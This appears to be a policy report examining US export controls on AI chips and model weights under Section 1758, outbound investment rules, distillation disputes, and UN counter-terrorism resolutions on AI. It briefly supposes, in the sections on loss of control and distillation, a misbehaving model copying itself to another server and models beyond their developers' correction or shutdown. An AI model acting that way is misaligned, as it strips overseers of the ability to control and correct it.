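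In *Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter* (2021), the bureau's acting head told the commission in September that the critics had misunderstood the task. He said the bureau was adding technologies to the existing Commerce Control List and did not plan a separate one. It had added 37 emerging technologies since the law passed, and multilateral regimes had adopted 36 of them. Kevin Wolf, who had run US export controls from 2010 to 2017 and was by then a partner at Akin Gump, agreed in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021) that the law requires a continuing process and not a separate list.

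Pelter's figure of 37 technologies overstates how productive the process was. The bureau added 24 of them in one day, all precursor chemicals. Rafaelof noted that these controls did not seem to match any of the 14 categories from 2018 and came out of talks already under way with other countries. The only AI technology among the 37 was the satellite-imagery software.

Pelter gave three reasons for the slow progress:

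- The agencies that fund cutting-edge research often take no part in export control, so they had to be brought in.
- It is hard to specify a technology while its direction is still unclear.
- Other countries, including China, were often close behind or level, so a control by the United States alone might achieve little.

Pelter also warned that controls could backfire. In 1999, the United States put commercial satellites under stricter rules than other countries did, and its share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported that Pelter accepted the criticism about speed but would not give up working with other countries to publish controls faster.

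That November, the commission proposed that Congress create a review group in the Executive Office of the President, under the secretary of defense, to identify the most sensitive technologies, according to a legal summary co-written by Alex Cotoia. This would have moved the work away from the Commerce Department but kept AI in the same process as the other technologies.

### One label instead of two

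In May 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped classifying technologies as "emerging" or "foundational". It announced the change in *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposal on four marine toxins. The toxins occur in nature, so they were hardly emerging, but the new methods that had made them easier to produce and purify arguably were. The bureau admitted that sorting technologies into the two groups had "sometimes delayed the imposition of controls". From then on it would call technologies in both groups "Section 1758 technologies".

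This is the clearest official admission that the law's terminology caused delays. The bureau did not say which controls had been late, though, and did not refer to AI in its explanation. It then moved quickly on the toxins. It had proposed to control them unilaterally if necessary, but by January 2023 they were on its list as controls agreed with the Australia Group.

The current tally is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division*, sorted here by field.

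| Field | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | 31 | 24 precursor chemicals, four marine toxins, machines that make peptides |
| Semiconductors and electronics | 6 | Software for designing advanced chips, diamond substrates |
| Cryptography, digital forensics and surveillance | 3 | Post-quantum encryption, tools that extract data from locked devices |
| Space and propulsion | 3 | Sub-orbital craft, a new type of combustion engine |
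| Other | 3 | Deep-sea acoustic sensors, machine tools that can also 3D-print |
| AI | 1 (expired in 2023) | Software for training networks to analyse satellite images |

The tally does not cover everything the government has done under Section 1758. It omits the items in a September 2024 rule on quantum computers, chip production and aerospace technology, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security cited its Section 1758 duty to seek multilateral control. More controls may follow. In June 2026 the bureau sent the White House a new rule on "critical technologies controls" for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). The public description linked the rule to Section 1758 but named no technology.

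### What a missing entry means for foreign investment

Section 1758 also affects foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Investors can usually choose whether to notify CFIUS of a deal, but they must for some deals involving "critical technologies". The law defines these as the technologies on existing control lists plus any the government identifies under Section 1758.

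A pilot programme that began in late 2018 required foreign investors to report certain deals in 27 industries, and it covered 114 transactions before it ended in February 2020. Later that year the Treasury tied the requirement to export controls instead. Since then, an investor has generally had to file on this ground if the American company would need a licence to export its technology to that investor. Foreign investors in an AI company usually have no such duty if its technology is not on the control list, so a slow listing process also narrows mandatory review.

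To convey the scale of the gap, Rafaelof cited a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. American AI start-ups received just over $17 billion in disclosed foreign investment between 2019 and 2020. Rafaelof thought clear definitions would probably have made notification mandatory for some of these deals. But the figure covers investment from all foreign countries and doesn't show how much of it was risky. CFIUS can also examine a deal that nobody has reported. In May 2020 it stopped a joint venture between Chinese investors and Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic exoskeletons. A missing entry makes a risky AI investment easier to overlook, but the government can still stop it.

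### Outbound investment: a common rule with thresholds for AI

The United States also restricts investment in the other direction. Under a Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025, Americans may not make certain investments in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and must report some others. This is a common framework, but it has separate tests for each technology. For AI, the tests include training compute:

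| Training compute of the AI system | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The investment is prohibited |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, mainly on biological sequence data | The investment is prohibited |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | The investor must notify the Treasury, unless a prohibition applies |

An investment is also prohibited, at any level of compute, if the Chinese company intends its system for military purposes, government intelligence or mass surveillance.

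The stricter limit for biological data shows that a framework covering several technologies can still be precise about AI. The limit addresses a danger of combining AI with biotechnology, although biotechnology is not one of the rule's three subjects.

The rule was originally based on an executive order, which a later president could have revoked. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into statute through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence bill. The act adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the technologies covered, and extends the restrictions beyond China to countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new regulations, and the existing rule stays in force until then. The act makes the AI restrictions harder to abolish, but they still apply to investors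 and not to how developers train or supervise models.

### Why did Section 1758 produce so little on AI?

One possible explanation is that sharing a process with other technologies delayed controls on AI. Officials spent years on the meaning of "emerging" and "foundational", and the same small bureau handled toxins, chips, spacecraft and AI. Wolf thought all the export control agencies had too few staff for their tasks. AI also seems to have become a lower priority. *Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis* lists the expert committee's priorities for 2025 as advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, quantum technology and space. Two of the bureau's officials, Gonzalez and Koren, wrote this undated presentation around the start of 2025.

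However, officials could work on AI without waiting to finish with the other technologies. Pelter described separate working groups for certain categories, organised with the National Security Council. When officials wanted to control a piece of AI software quickly, they used a faster route. That control failed because other countries did not agree to it and the United States chose not to continue alone. A law on AI exports with the same duty to consult Wassenaar would have run into the same difficulty. Congress stated its preference for multilateral controls in the 2018 act as a whole, not just in Section 1758.

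The other explanation is that AI is hard to define as an item that crosses a border. Wolf contrasted it with a missile, which experts can take apart to see which components and software it needs. He told the commission that AI and quantum computing are "not always just things" but largely know-how that people around the world develop with widely available tools. Much of the AI on the 2018 list would have done badly on three of Wassenaar's criteria: whether members can specify an item clearly and objectively, whether they can control its export, and whether it is available elsewhere.

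The peptide synthesizer, the most recent item in the bureau's tally, shows that officials need a measurable threshold. Scientists use these machines to make short chains of amino acids, and officials worried that someone could use them to make toxins. Gonzalez and Koren explain how the government assessed the machines' maturity, uses, market and foreign suppliers, which included firms in Britain and Sweden. The resulting entry covers machines that are at least partly automated and can make one millimole or more of a peptide, which a manufacturer can easily check. There was no comparable measure for "reinforcement learning" or "natural language processing" in 2018.

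Quantum technology is a fairer comparison, because Wolf had considered it as hard to define as AI and it went through the same process. By September 2024, the United States and several partner countries had imposed export controls on quantum computers and related components without waiting for agreement under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Quantum computers were probably easier to control because they are machines with measurable properties.

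AI could be defined in regulations too. The outbound investment rule uses a training compute threshold, and in January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security used a similar one to define certain model weights as a controlled item. The bureau never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). But training compute was not yet an established legal threshold when the bureau asked for comments in 2018, so an office devoted to AI alone would have had much the same difficulty defining it in the early years.

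Wolf also argued that officials could not know what to control until the government decided what it meant by "national security". It could mean keeping a military lead, protecting supply chains or preventing human rights abuses, and each would lead to different controls. This criticism applies to every technology on the list, including AI.

On balance, the process produced few AI controls more because AI is hard to define than because AI shared the process with other technologies. Sharing the process probably did the most harm abroad. Wassenaar decides by consensus among more than 40 countries, including Russia, and Wolf pointed out that no single group of countries leads in all the emerging technologies. He recommended a separate group of allies for each technology, such as semiconductors or biotechnology. A small group of countries with strong AI industries might have agreed to control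 the satellite-imagery software, but they would still have had to define "geospatial". At home, the government found AI chips, one of the eleven AI examples from 2018, easier to target. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, outside the Section 1758 process.

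## Did export controls written for AI fill the gap?

The Bureau of Industry and Security produced only one narrow AI control through the Section 1758 process, but it also wrote much stricter rules for AI chips and later for AI models. It wrote both under the same 2018 act and chiefly with China in mind, so the stricter rules are a fairer comparison with the Section 1758 process than a foreign law would be. They aren't limited to AI, since the first of them also covers supercomputers and the machines that make chips.

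### The chip rules of 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its first chip rule on October 7, 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips, run supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

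According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials worried that foreign armies and intelligence services would use AI for faster and more accurate military decisions, for logistics, and for autonomous systems that jam radar or intercept signals. Officials also expected governments to use AI to monitor their citizens.

Controlling chips spared the Bureau of Industry and Security from having to define AI. Developers need large clusters of chips to train a frontier model, and officials can measure a chip's speed. A model's design is much harder to control because, as the bureau points out, developers often publish their designs and competitors can reverse-engineer unpublished ones.

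The first version of the rule took into account how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could get around it by designing versions for China that exchanged data more slowly but were still powerful. In October 2023 the bureau replaced that test with one based on performance density, which is processing power relative to the chip's area, according to a summary on Mondaq. Companies also had to notify the bureau before selling some chips just below the new limits. The same revision extended the licence requirement to firms headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) made further changes.

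### How officials measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length corrects for this. Nvidia's H200, for example, can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,832. It does half as many on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is almost the same.

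Exporting a data-centre chip to China requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and the H200 is well above that limit. Until January 2026, officials would normally have refused the licence. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), they now decide case by case for chips that are below both a higher TPP limit and a limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads and writes its own memory. The table applies both limits to the H200 and the newer B200, using Nvidia's approximate specifications.

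| | H200 | B200 | Limit for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, in trillions | 1,979 | 4,500 | None |
| TPP | 15,832 | 36,000 | Below 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second | 4,800 | 8,000 | Below 6,500 |
| Licence application for China | Decided case by case | Normally refused | |

Anyone with a data sheet can do this calculation. By contrast, exporters of the satellite-imagery software of 2020 had to guess what "geospatial" meant.

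### The January 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, days before a change of administration, the bureau announced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips and, for the first time, for the weights of the most advanced models. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the control on weights applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the bureau would presume that it should deny a licence. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that the control covered only closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private.

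A common estimate of training compute for a language model is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. Suppose a company trains a model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

This total is above the threshold, so the company would have needed a licence to store the weights on a server in another country. With half as much data, the total would be 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the control would not apply. The control would also not apply to the model trained on all the data if the company had published the weights for anyone to download.

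The bureau also claimed authority over some closed-weight models that foreign companies trained abroad, on the grounds that the companies had used chips made with American technology. The claim could cover models that had never been in the United States.

California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same threshold to decide who must report safety incidents. The threshold only determines which models a rule covers, and legislators can attach any duty to it.

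### Withdrawal

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it wanted to avoid "burdensome new regulatory requirements" and strain on diplomatic relations, according to National Law Review's *BIS Issues Four Key Updates on Advanced Computing and AI Export Controls* (2025). Industry and allied governments had protested. The bureau left the earlier chip controls in place and warned that a company might need a licence for chips it knows will train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction.

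Writing the 2025 rule for AI alone didn't guarantee that it would be stable. Formal repeal took another 18 months, and the rules were unclear in the meantime. On May 31, 2026 the bureau issued guidance that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries need licences for advanced chips. The official position was that this requirement had existed since 2023 (Quartz, 2026). However, NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the bureau had created an opening for such sales by announcing that it would not enforce the 2025 rule, and that nobody knew how many chips had been sold this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes doubt about which parts of the 2025 rule were still valid.

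### The rules in force in December 2026

| Date | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, revised in 2023 and 2024 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China and some other countries | In force, with later changes |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licences for advanced chips and for some model weights | Never enforced; formally rescinded on November 19, 2026 |
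| January 15, 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China | In force |
| November 19, 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for chips going to five more countries | In force; public comments open until January 19, 2027 |

Under the January 2026 rule, exporters who want to sell H200-class chips to China must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for theirs. A company may not ship more than half as much of a product to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue, which the government collects through a tariff as the chips pass through the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Jeffrey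 Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The November 2026 rule closes a gap much older than the chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent time on them in Malaysia. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented out computing power in this way, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

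A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is the combined score of about 760 H200 chips. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the limit is far below what a frontier training run requires. To prevent companies from splitting the work, the bureau counts linked data centres that share a workload as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau exempted systems that recommend products or posts because it didn't consider them the same kind of threat.

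The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Shipments to American companies' facilities there are exempt if the exporter reports them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has eased some restrictions by suspending a 2025 rule that extended restrictions on blacklisted firms to their affiliates. The suspension lasts until January 10, 2027, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

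Congress was considering further measures in November 2026. The House had passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export control law to cover remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Proposals in the Senate would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced chips to China, have the Commerce Department track chips, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

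### What the controls can do about loss of control

A company that trains a frontier model in an American data centre and runs it there needs no export licence for the model. These controls don't require the company to test, monitor or contain it. They apply when someone sends chips or weights abroad, transfers them once they are there, or rents out computing power to certain foreign companies.

When the bureau explained the January 2025 rule, it quoted an October 2024 presidential memorandum warning that "harmful outcomes could occur even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections. But the dangers the bureau discussed in detail were all forms of misuse, such as cyberattacks, mass surveillance and novices making biological weapons, and the licences were meant to stop theft and diversion.

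One part of the 2025 rule could have incidentally helped prevent loss of control. The bureau wanted companies that stored the weights of the most advanced models abroad to keep them under strict security. Measures that make weights hard to steal may also make it harder for a misbehaving model to copy itself to another server. But the requirement would have protected only the copies held abroad, and the rule never took effect in practice.

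The licensing of H200-class chips shows how little the present controls address the problem. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The laboratory must have the necessary expertise and no financial interest in the sale, much as one would want for a safety test of a frontier model, but it checks the chips' speed and memory to confirm that they are no better than the exporter said. Buyers must also ensure that weights trained on the chips don't go to users unknown to the bureau, according to Fenwick's *BIS Opens Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China*, but the licence conditions don't cover how those models behave.

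### Do limits on computing power buy time or speed up a race?

Chip controls might still reduce the risk of losing control of AI indirectly, by slowing its development abroad. Developers who can't get enough advanced chips will reach a given level of capability later. Fewer companies then work at the frontier, so a dangerous system could get out of control in fewer places. The leading companies can also stop to run tests with less fear that a competitor will overtake them, and researchers have longer to find ways of controlling the models.

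Chips are also easy to count, unlike ideas, even though there are many of them. If governments ever agreed to slow AI development, they would need to know who had enough chips to cheat. The Senate's chip-tracking proposal is meant to catch smugglers, but the same records could help inspectors check compliance with such an agreement.

The opposing argument is that the controls make a race more likely, or faster. A government that expects to be cut off has a reason to build its own chip industry, and the controls lose their effect once it has one. Developers who are short of chips learn to train good models with fewer. A country that fears falling permanently behind may also skip safety tests to catch up, and it has less reason to trust a proposal to slow down from the government that cut it off. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the bureau announced the November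 2026 rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Some of this criticism doesn't depend on any view about AI safety. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, judged the controls by the three factors in Section 1758. She concluded that controls on AI hardware might bring small short-term benefits but could be counterproductive overall, and that many software controls would not work, which she thinks is why officials have imposed so few of them. She treats the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a continuing test of how well the controls work.

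The effect of the controls depends largely on what China would have done without them. In 2015, seven years before the first chip rule, China set targets for making more of its own chips, so the controls can't have started that effort, although they may well have accelerated it. Slower progress in China would also not directly affect the models that American companies are training.

The argument that the controls gain time therefore holds only if someone uses that time. The controls never require American developers to slow down, and the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the 2025 rule partly by the need to keep the United States in the lead. The decision to sell H200 chips weakens the argument further, because the government gave up some of that lead for commercial reasons without asking for anything on safety in return. Chip controls could be a useful part of a plan to keep AI under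 control, but the government would have to add other measures.

### Copying a model through its answers

A dispute over distillation shows another limit of export controls. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains a weaker one on the answers. The weaker model learns to give similar answers and so picks up some of the stronger model's abilities.

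On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had defended the practice in talks that July, reportedly calling it a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Distillation is indeed common in the industry and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones.

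People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. If the official is right, the chip controls have delayed Chinese developers less than the controls' supporters hoped.

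Export law is a poor tool against distillation because no controlled item crosses a border. The chips and weights stay in the American company's data centre, and only text leaves it. The bureau has long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server but cannot download it does not receive an export. The November 2026 rule narrowed this principle for computing power but did not abolish it. The 2025 control on weights would not have covered a model's output even if it had survived.

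Distillation also affects loss of control. The company that trains the new model decides how to test and safeguard it, and the original developer can't correct it or switch it off. Requiring the original developer to make its own model safe would not solve this, although requiring it to detect and block large-scale copying might slow distillation.

### More precise rules with the same purpose

Separate rules served Congress's 2018 security goals better than the shared process did. The rules for AI chips set numerical limits, and the bureau revised them repeatedly without having to reopen the entries on toxins or spacecraft. But their success came partly from the decision to control hardware, as with quantum computers.

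The purpose of export controls hardly changed when they were written for AI. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security used "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" because a recent executive order had changed the official term. The rule lists more effective weapons, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation as threats, all of which require a hostile user. Despite the new term, it does not mention the danger of losing control of a superintelligence. In a June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), members of Congress similarly described protecting the American advantage in semiconductors as essential to national security.

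The export controls written for AI don't address the risk of losing control of it either, so sharing a framework with other technologies can't explain the omission. The 2018 act is a better explanation, because it gives the bureau power mainly over what leaves the country and what foreign companies then do with it. Even officials worried about that risk would have needed another law to require safety tests for a model that stays in the United States.

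## How does UN counter-terrorism policy treat AI?

The UN's counter-terrorism bodies deal with how terrorists use a technology, wherever they obtained it, whereas American export controls apply when a technology crosses a border. The UN bodies list AI as one of several such technologies. In 2026, a dispute mostly about other subjects kept governments from updating the list.

### Two tracks

The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, adopted the Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy in 2006. The strategy has four parts, called pillars: dealing with the conditions in which terrorism spreads, preventing and combating terrorism, building states' ability to do so, and protecting human rights and the rule of law. Every two or three years the Assembly reviews the strategy and passes a new resolution on it. These resolutions don't bind states, and Saul points out that no mechanism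 checks whether states carry them out. The texts have grown from seven pages for the original strategy to 28 for the 2023 review resolution.

The other track runs through the Security Council, which can impose binding duties on every state. It did so in resolution 1373, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set up a Counter-Terrorism Committee to monitor how states carried it out. The committee's expert staff visits countries to assess them. In 2025 the staff visited seven, including Norway, Chad and Somalia, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists' Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability*. But what the committee has written about emerging technologies is only advice.

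*Beyond Incremental Reform* (Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) describes a counter-terrorism system of 46 UN entities and outside partners. In 2006, only three UN entities had a counter-terrorism mandate.

### The Delhi Declaration

In October 2022 the Counter-Terrorism Committee held a special meeting in Mumbai and New Delhi on terrorists' use of new technology. It ended with the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Delhi Declaration on countering the use of new and emerging technologies* (2022). Despite its title, the declaration never mentions AI in any of its 35 paragraphs. The committee chose three themes for further work:

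- information and communications technology, such as the social media platforms that terrorists use to recruit people and incite attacks;
- new ways of paying and raising money, such as virtual assets and crowdfunding;
- drones, which terrorists use to attack infrastructure and public places and to smuggle drugs and arms.

The first theme's official name also includes "Emerging Technologies", so the committee could address AI under that theme, but it didn't plan any work on AI alone.

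UN officials already knew that terrorists might use AI. A UN report on the 2021 Counter-Terrorism Week had named AI, robotics, 3D printing, big data and biotechnology as fields that terrorists could exploit. The committee more likely left AI out of its declaration because it concentrated on technologies that terrorists were already using widely. It adopted the declaration on October 29, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

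The committee was much more specific about drones than about AI. It called on states to find out how particular terrorist groups acquire drones and parts, to develop ways of detecting and disrupting this, and to work with manufacturers. A similar request about AI would have involved the companies that develop models.

The committee also announced that it would write non-binding guiding principles to help states, and it asked its staff to analyse where states lacked the capacity to respond. Drones were the first technology to get principles of their own. The committee adopted the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles at the end of 2023, while the United Arab Emirates chaired it, as the Emirati newspaper Aletihad reported. There are four:

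1. States should include drones in their counter-terrorism strategies and laws.
2. They should improve their understanding of the threat.
3. They should develop ways to detect, identify, deter and respond to hostile drones.
4. They should train people and exchange information with other countries.

A second set, the Algeria Guiding Principles, later covered new financial technologies.

The Abu Dhabi principles are some evidence that technologies can share a label and still get individual attention. The committee started from a declaration on emerging technologies in general and produced separate guidance on drones about a year later. It could do the same for AI without reopening anything else. The case for drone guidance was easier to make, though, because states could point to actual attacks.

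### How AI got into the Assembly's text

The General Assembly named AI in the eighth review of its counter-terrorism strategy, eight months after the Delhi meeting. *The United Nations Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* (UN General Assembly, 2023) mentions AI in only one paragraph, which lists it with 3D printing, virtual assets and drones. An April 2023 draft (United Nations, 2023) shows that negotiators had considered saying more about AI.

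| | Draft, April 2023 | Adopted text, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What states should consider | Measures to prevent and counter the acquisition and use of these technologies by terrorists | Measures to counter their use by terrorists |
| Technologies named | AI, 3D printing, virtual assets, unmanned aircraft, weaponised commercial drones | The same |
| Limits on those measures | International law, and in particular freedom of expression, freedom of association and privacy | International law |
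| Drones | An additional paragraph on understanding the risks and disrupting terrorists' supply | No additional paragraph |
| The Delhi meeting | Mentioned, along with the declaration | Mentioned, without the declaration |

The deletion of "acquisition" probably matters most for AI. A government can try to counter terrorists' use of AI through its police and intelligence services. To stop terrorists from acquiring a capable model, it would have to deal with developers, including those that publish their model weights for anyone to download. Even in the draft, states only had to "consider" such measures.

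The Assembly also dropped privacy and free expression from the paragraph. It may have done so only to shorten the text, because elsewhere in the resolution it reaffirms that all counter-terrorism measures must comply with human rights law. It cut more about drones than about AI, so the cuts weren't aimed at AI.

The paragraph that remained has had some practical use. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism cites it as part of the mandate for a programme that has produced twelve publications and is described in the United Nations' *Cybersecurity and New Technologies*. In the resolution's next paragraph, the Assembly also asked the office to help states deal with new technologies when they request it. UN staff need agreed text before they can start work on a subject, and a brief mention in a list can be enough.

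### The ninth review

The next review fell in 2026, the strategy's twentieth anniversary. Governments had approved every earlier review by consensus. In January the president of the Assembly chose the ambassadors of Finland and Morocco to lead the talks. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *The United Nations Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* dates the appointment to January 7, while Saul places it at the end of the month and considers it late.

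The negotiations ran from March to June. According to Saul, governments no longer agreed on what the review was for. Some wanted more on AI and other emerging technologies, terrorist financing and border security. Others wanted the Assembly to deal with hate speech, discrimination or separatism, and many cared most about human rights. The first revised draft came with a long compilation of proposals, and delegations had little time to consult their governments before negotiating.

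The United States wanted a much shorter text. The 2023 resolution has 123 numbered paragraphs and eight pages of preamble. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the US delegate told the Assembly that the country had proposed a text of 14 paragraphs in March and one of 55 on June 8. Saul agrees that shortening the resolution was reasonable in itself, but objects to what the Americans cut. Their June draft left out references to privacy, surveillance, gender and the harm that counter-terrorism measures can do. It kept the provisions on AI, biometrics, watch lists, passenger data and terrorist financing, and expanded some of them.

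Accounts of how other governments received the draft differ. The American delegate said many supported it in principle, and that the two ambassadors leading the talks had refused to base them on it. Saul writes that it "sank like a lead balloon". Neither is neutral. Saul is the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, and the draft also dropped references to the rapporteur's mandate.

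With agreement unlikely, Finland and Morocco resorted to what diplomats call a technical rollover, in which states readopt the old text almost unchanged. The president of the Assembly circulated the draft on June 24. Neither a proposed amendment nor a proposed change to that amendment came to a vote.

The Assembly voted on July 1, 2026, the day the UN's separate scientific panel on AI released its report. The vote was 140 in favour and three against (Argentina, Israel and the United States), with Japan abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. Japan's delegate later said the abstention was a technical error and that Japan had meant to vote in favour. Saul gives the result as 141 to 3, which is the total if Japan's intended vote is included.

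None of the three opponents objected to the AI paragraph when they explained their votes. The United States complained about the resolution's length and its references to gender, diversity programmes and the UN's development goals. Argentina wanted a review that took every country's concerns into account and avoided duplication. Israel came closest to discussing technology when its delegate said that terrorist organisations adapt and exploit emerging technologies, while the Assembly had passed "the very same text as June 2023".

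The United States had welcomed nearly the same text three years before its 2026 vote, but its policy on the UN had since changed. In VOA's *U.S. Welcomes Review and Adoption of UN Global Counterterrorism Strategy*, an American diplomat mentioned drones and AI among the technologies that terrorists were using.

### Did other disputes block the AI wording?

Governments on opposing sides wanted the resolution to say more about AI. The American draft kept or widened the AI provisions. Egypt's delegate, who voted in favour of the resolution, complained that it left out proposals by the Islamic countries, the largest negotiating bloc with 57 members. These included a warning about terrorist groups' use of AI. The bloc also wanted the Assembly to condemn the burning of the Quran and attacks on mosques, and it protested most about that omission. Both the United States and the Islamic bloc attached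 their AI proposals to demands that others refused, and neither got its AI proposals into the resolution.

A dispute over gender, religion and the length of the text held up wording on AI, even though the parties seem to have agreed more than usual about AI itself. Critics of common frameworks would expect this kind of problem. The next review is due in 2029, so the AI paragraph of June 2023 will probably stand for six years.

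However, governments might also have quarrelled over a resolution on AI alone, because although they all worried about terrorists using AI, they were less united about what states may do in response. The American draft strengthened the language on AI and biometrics while removing references to privacy and surveillance. Saul, as special rapporteur, had asked for stronger human rights protection in the use of new technologies. The EU's delegate wanted states to respect human rights when they used such technologies against terrorism.

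Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues find that violent groups exploit AI-driven disinformation, but also that governments routinely use emerging technologies to watch and silence their critics. States have never agreed on a legal definition of terrorism, so a government can call its opponents terrorists and present surveillance of them as one of the "additional measures" that the Assembly asked for. A wider AI provision without safeguards could therefore have made such abuse worse in some countries.

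Lack of time was another obstacle. Indonesia's delegate asked for longer negotiations in future, according to a United Nations transcript of the afternoon debate. Kruse, the Emirati envoy for counter-terrorism, described months of "rapid discussions" that ended without agreement on substance. Uruguay's delegate blamed a lack of political will. Nobody seems to have tried to pass a short resolution on terrorist use of AI, which would have needed less time and might well have passed.

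The delay has probably done little practical damage so far. The list in the 2023 paragraph is explicitly open-ended, and the paragraph allows states to take any lawful measure against terrorist use of AI, so they don't have to wait until 2029 to act. The Security Council's committee can also write principles on AI whenever its members agree. But governments lost the chance to replace "consider additional measures" with something more definite, such as asking states to work with AI developers as the Delhi Declaration asks them to work with drone manufacturers.

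### Would an updated text have covered loss of control?

Every AI proposal that Saul or the delegates described was about terrorists who use AI, or about what governments may do to stop terrorists. The discussion came closest to AI agents that act on their own in the July 1 debate, when Malaysia's delegate warned of "automated planning of attacks", but in that scenario the agent does what a terrorist wants. The delegates did not discuss systems that act against the wishes of the people who run them. If the Assembly had reviewed its AI paragraph separately, with the same diplomats and proposals, it would almost certainly have produced a better paragraph about terrorists without addressing such systems.

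### What is known about terrorist use of AI

UN officials say terrorists' use of AI is growing. In February 2026 Alexandre Zouev, acting head of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, presented the Secretary-General's latest report on Islamic State to the Security Council. He said that AI and other technologies were increasingly helping to radicalise and recruit people, above all children and young people. He added that commercial satellite links were giving terrorists cheap and secure communications.

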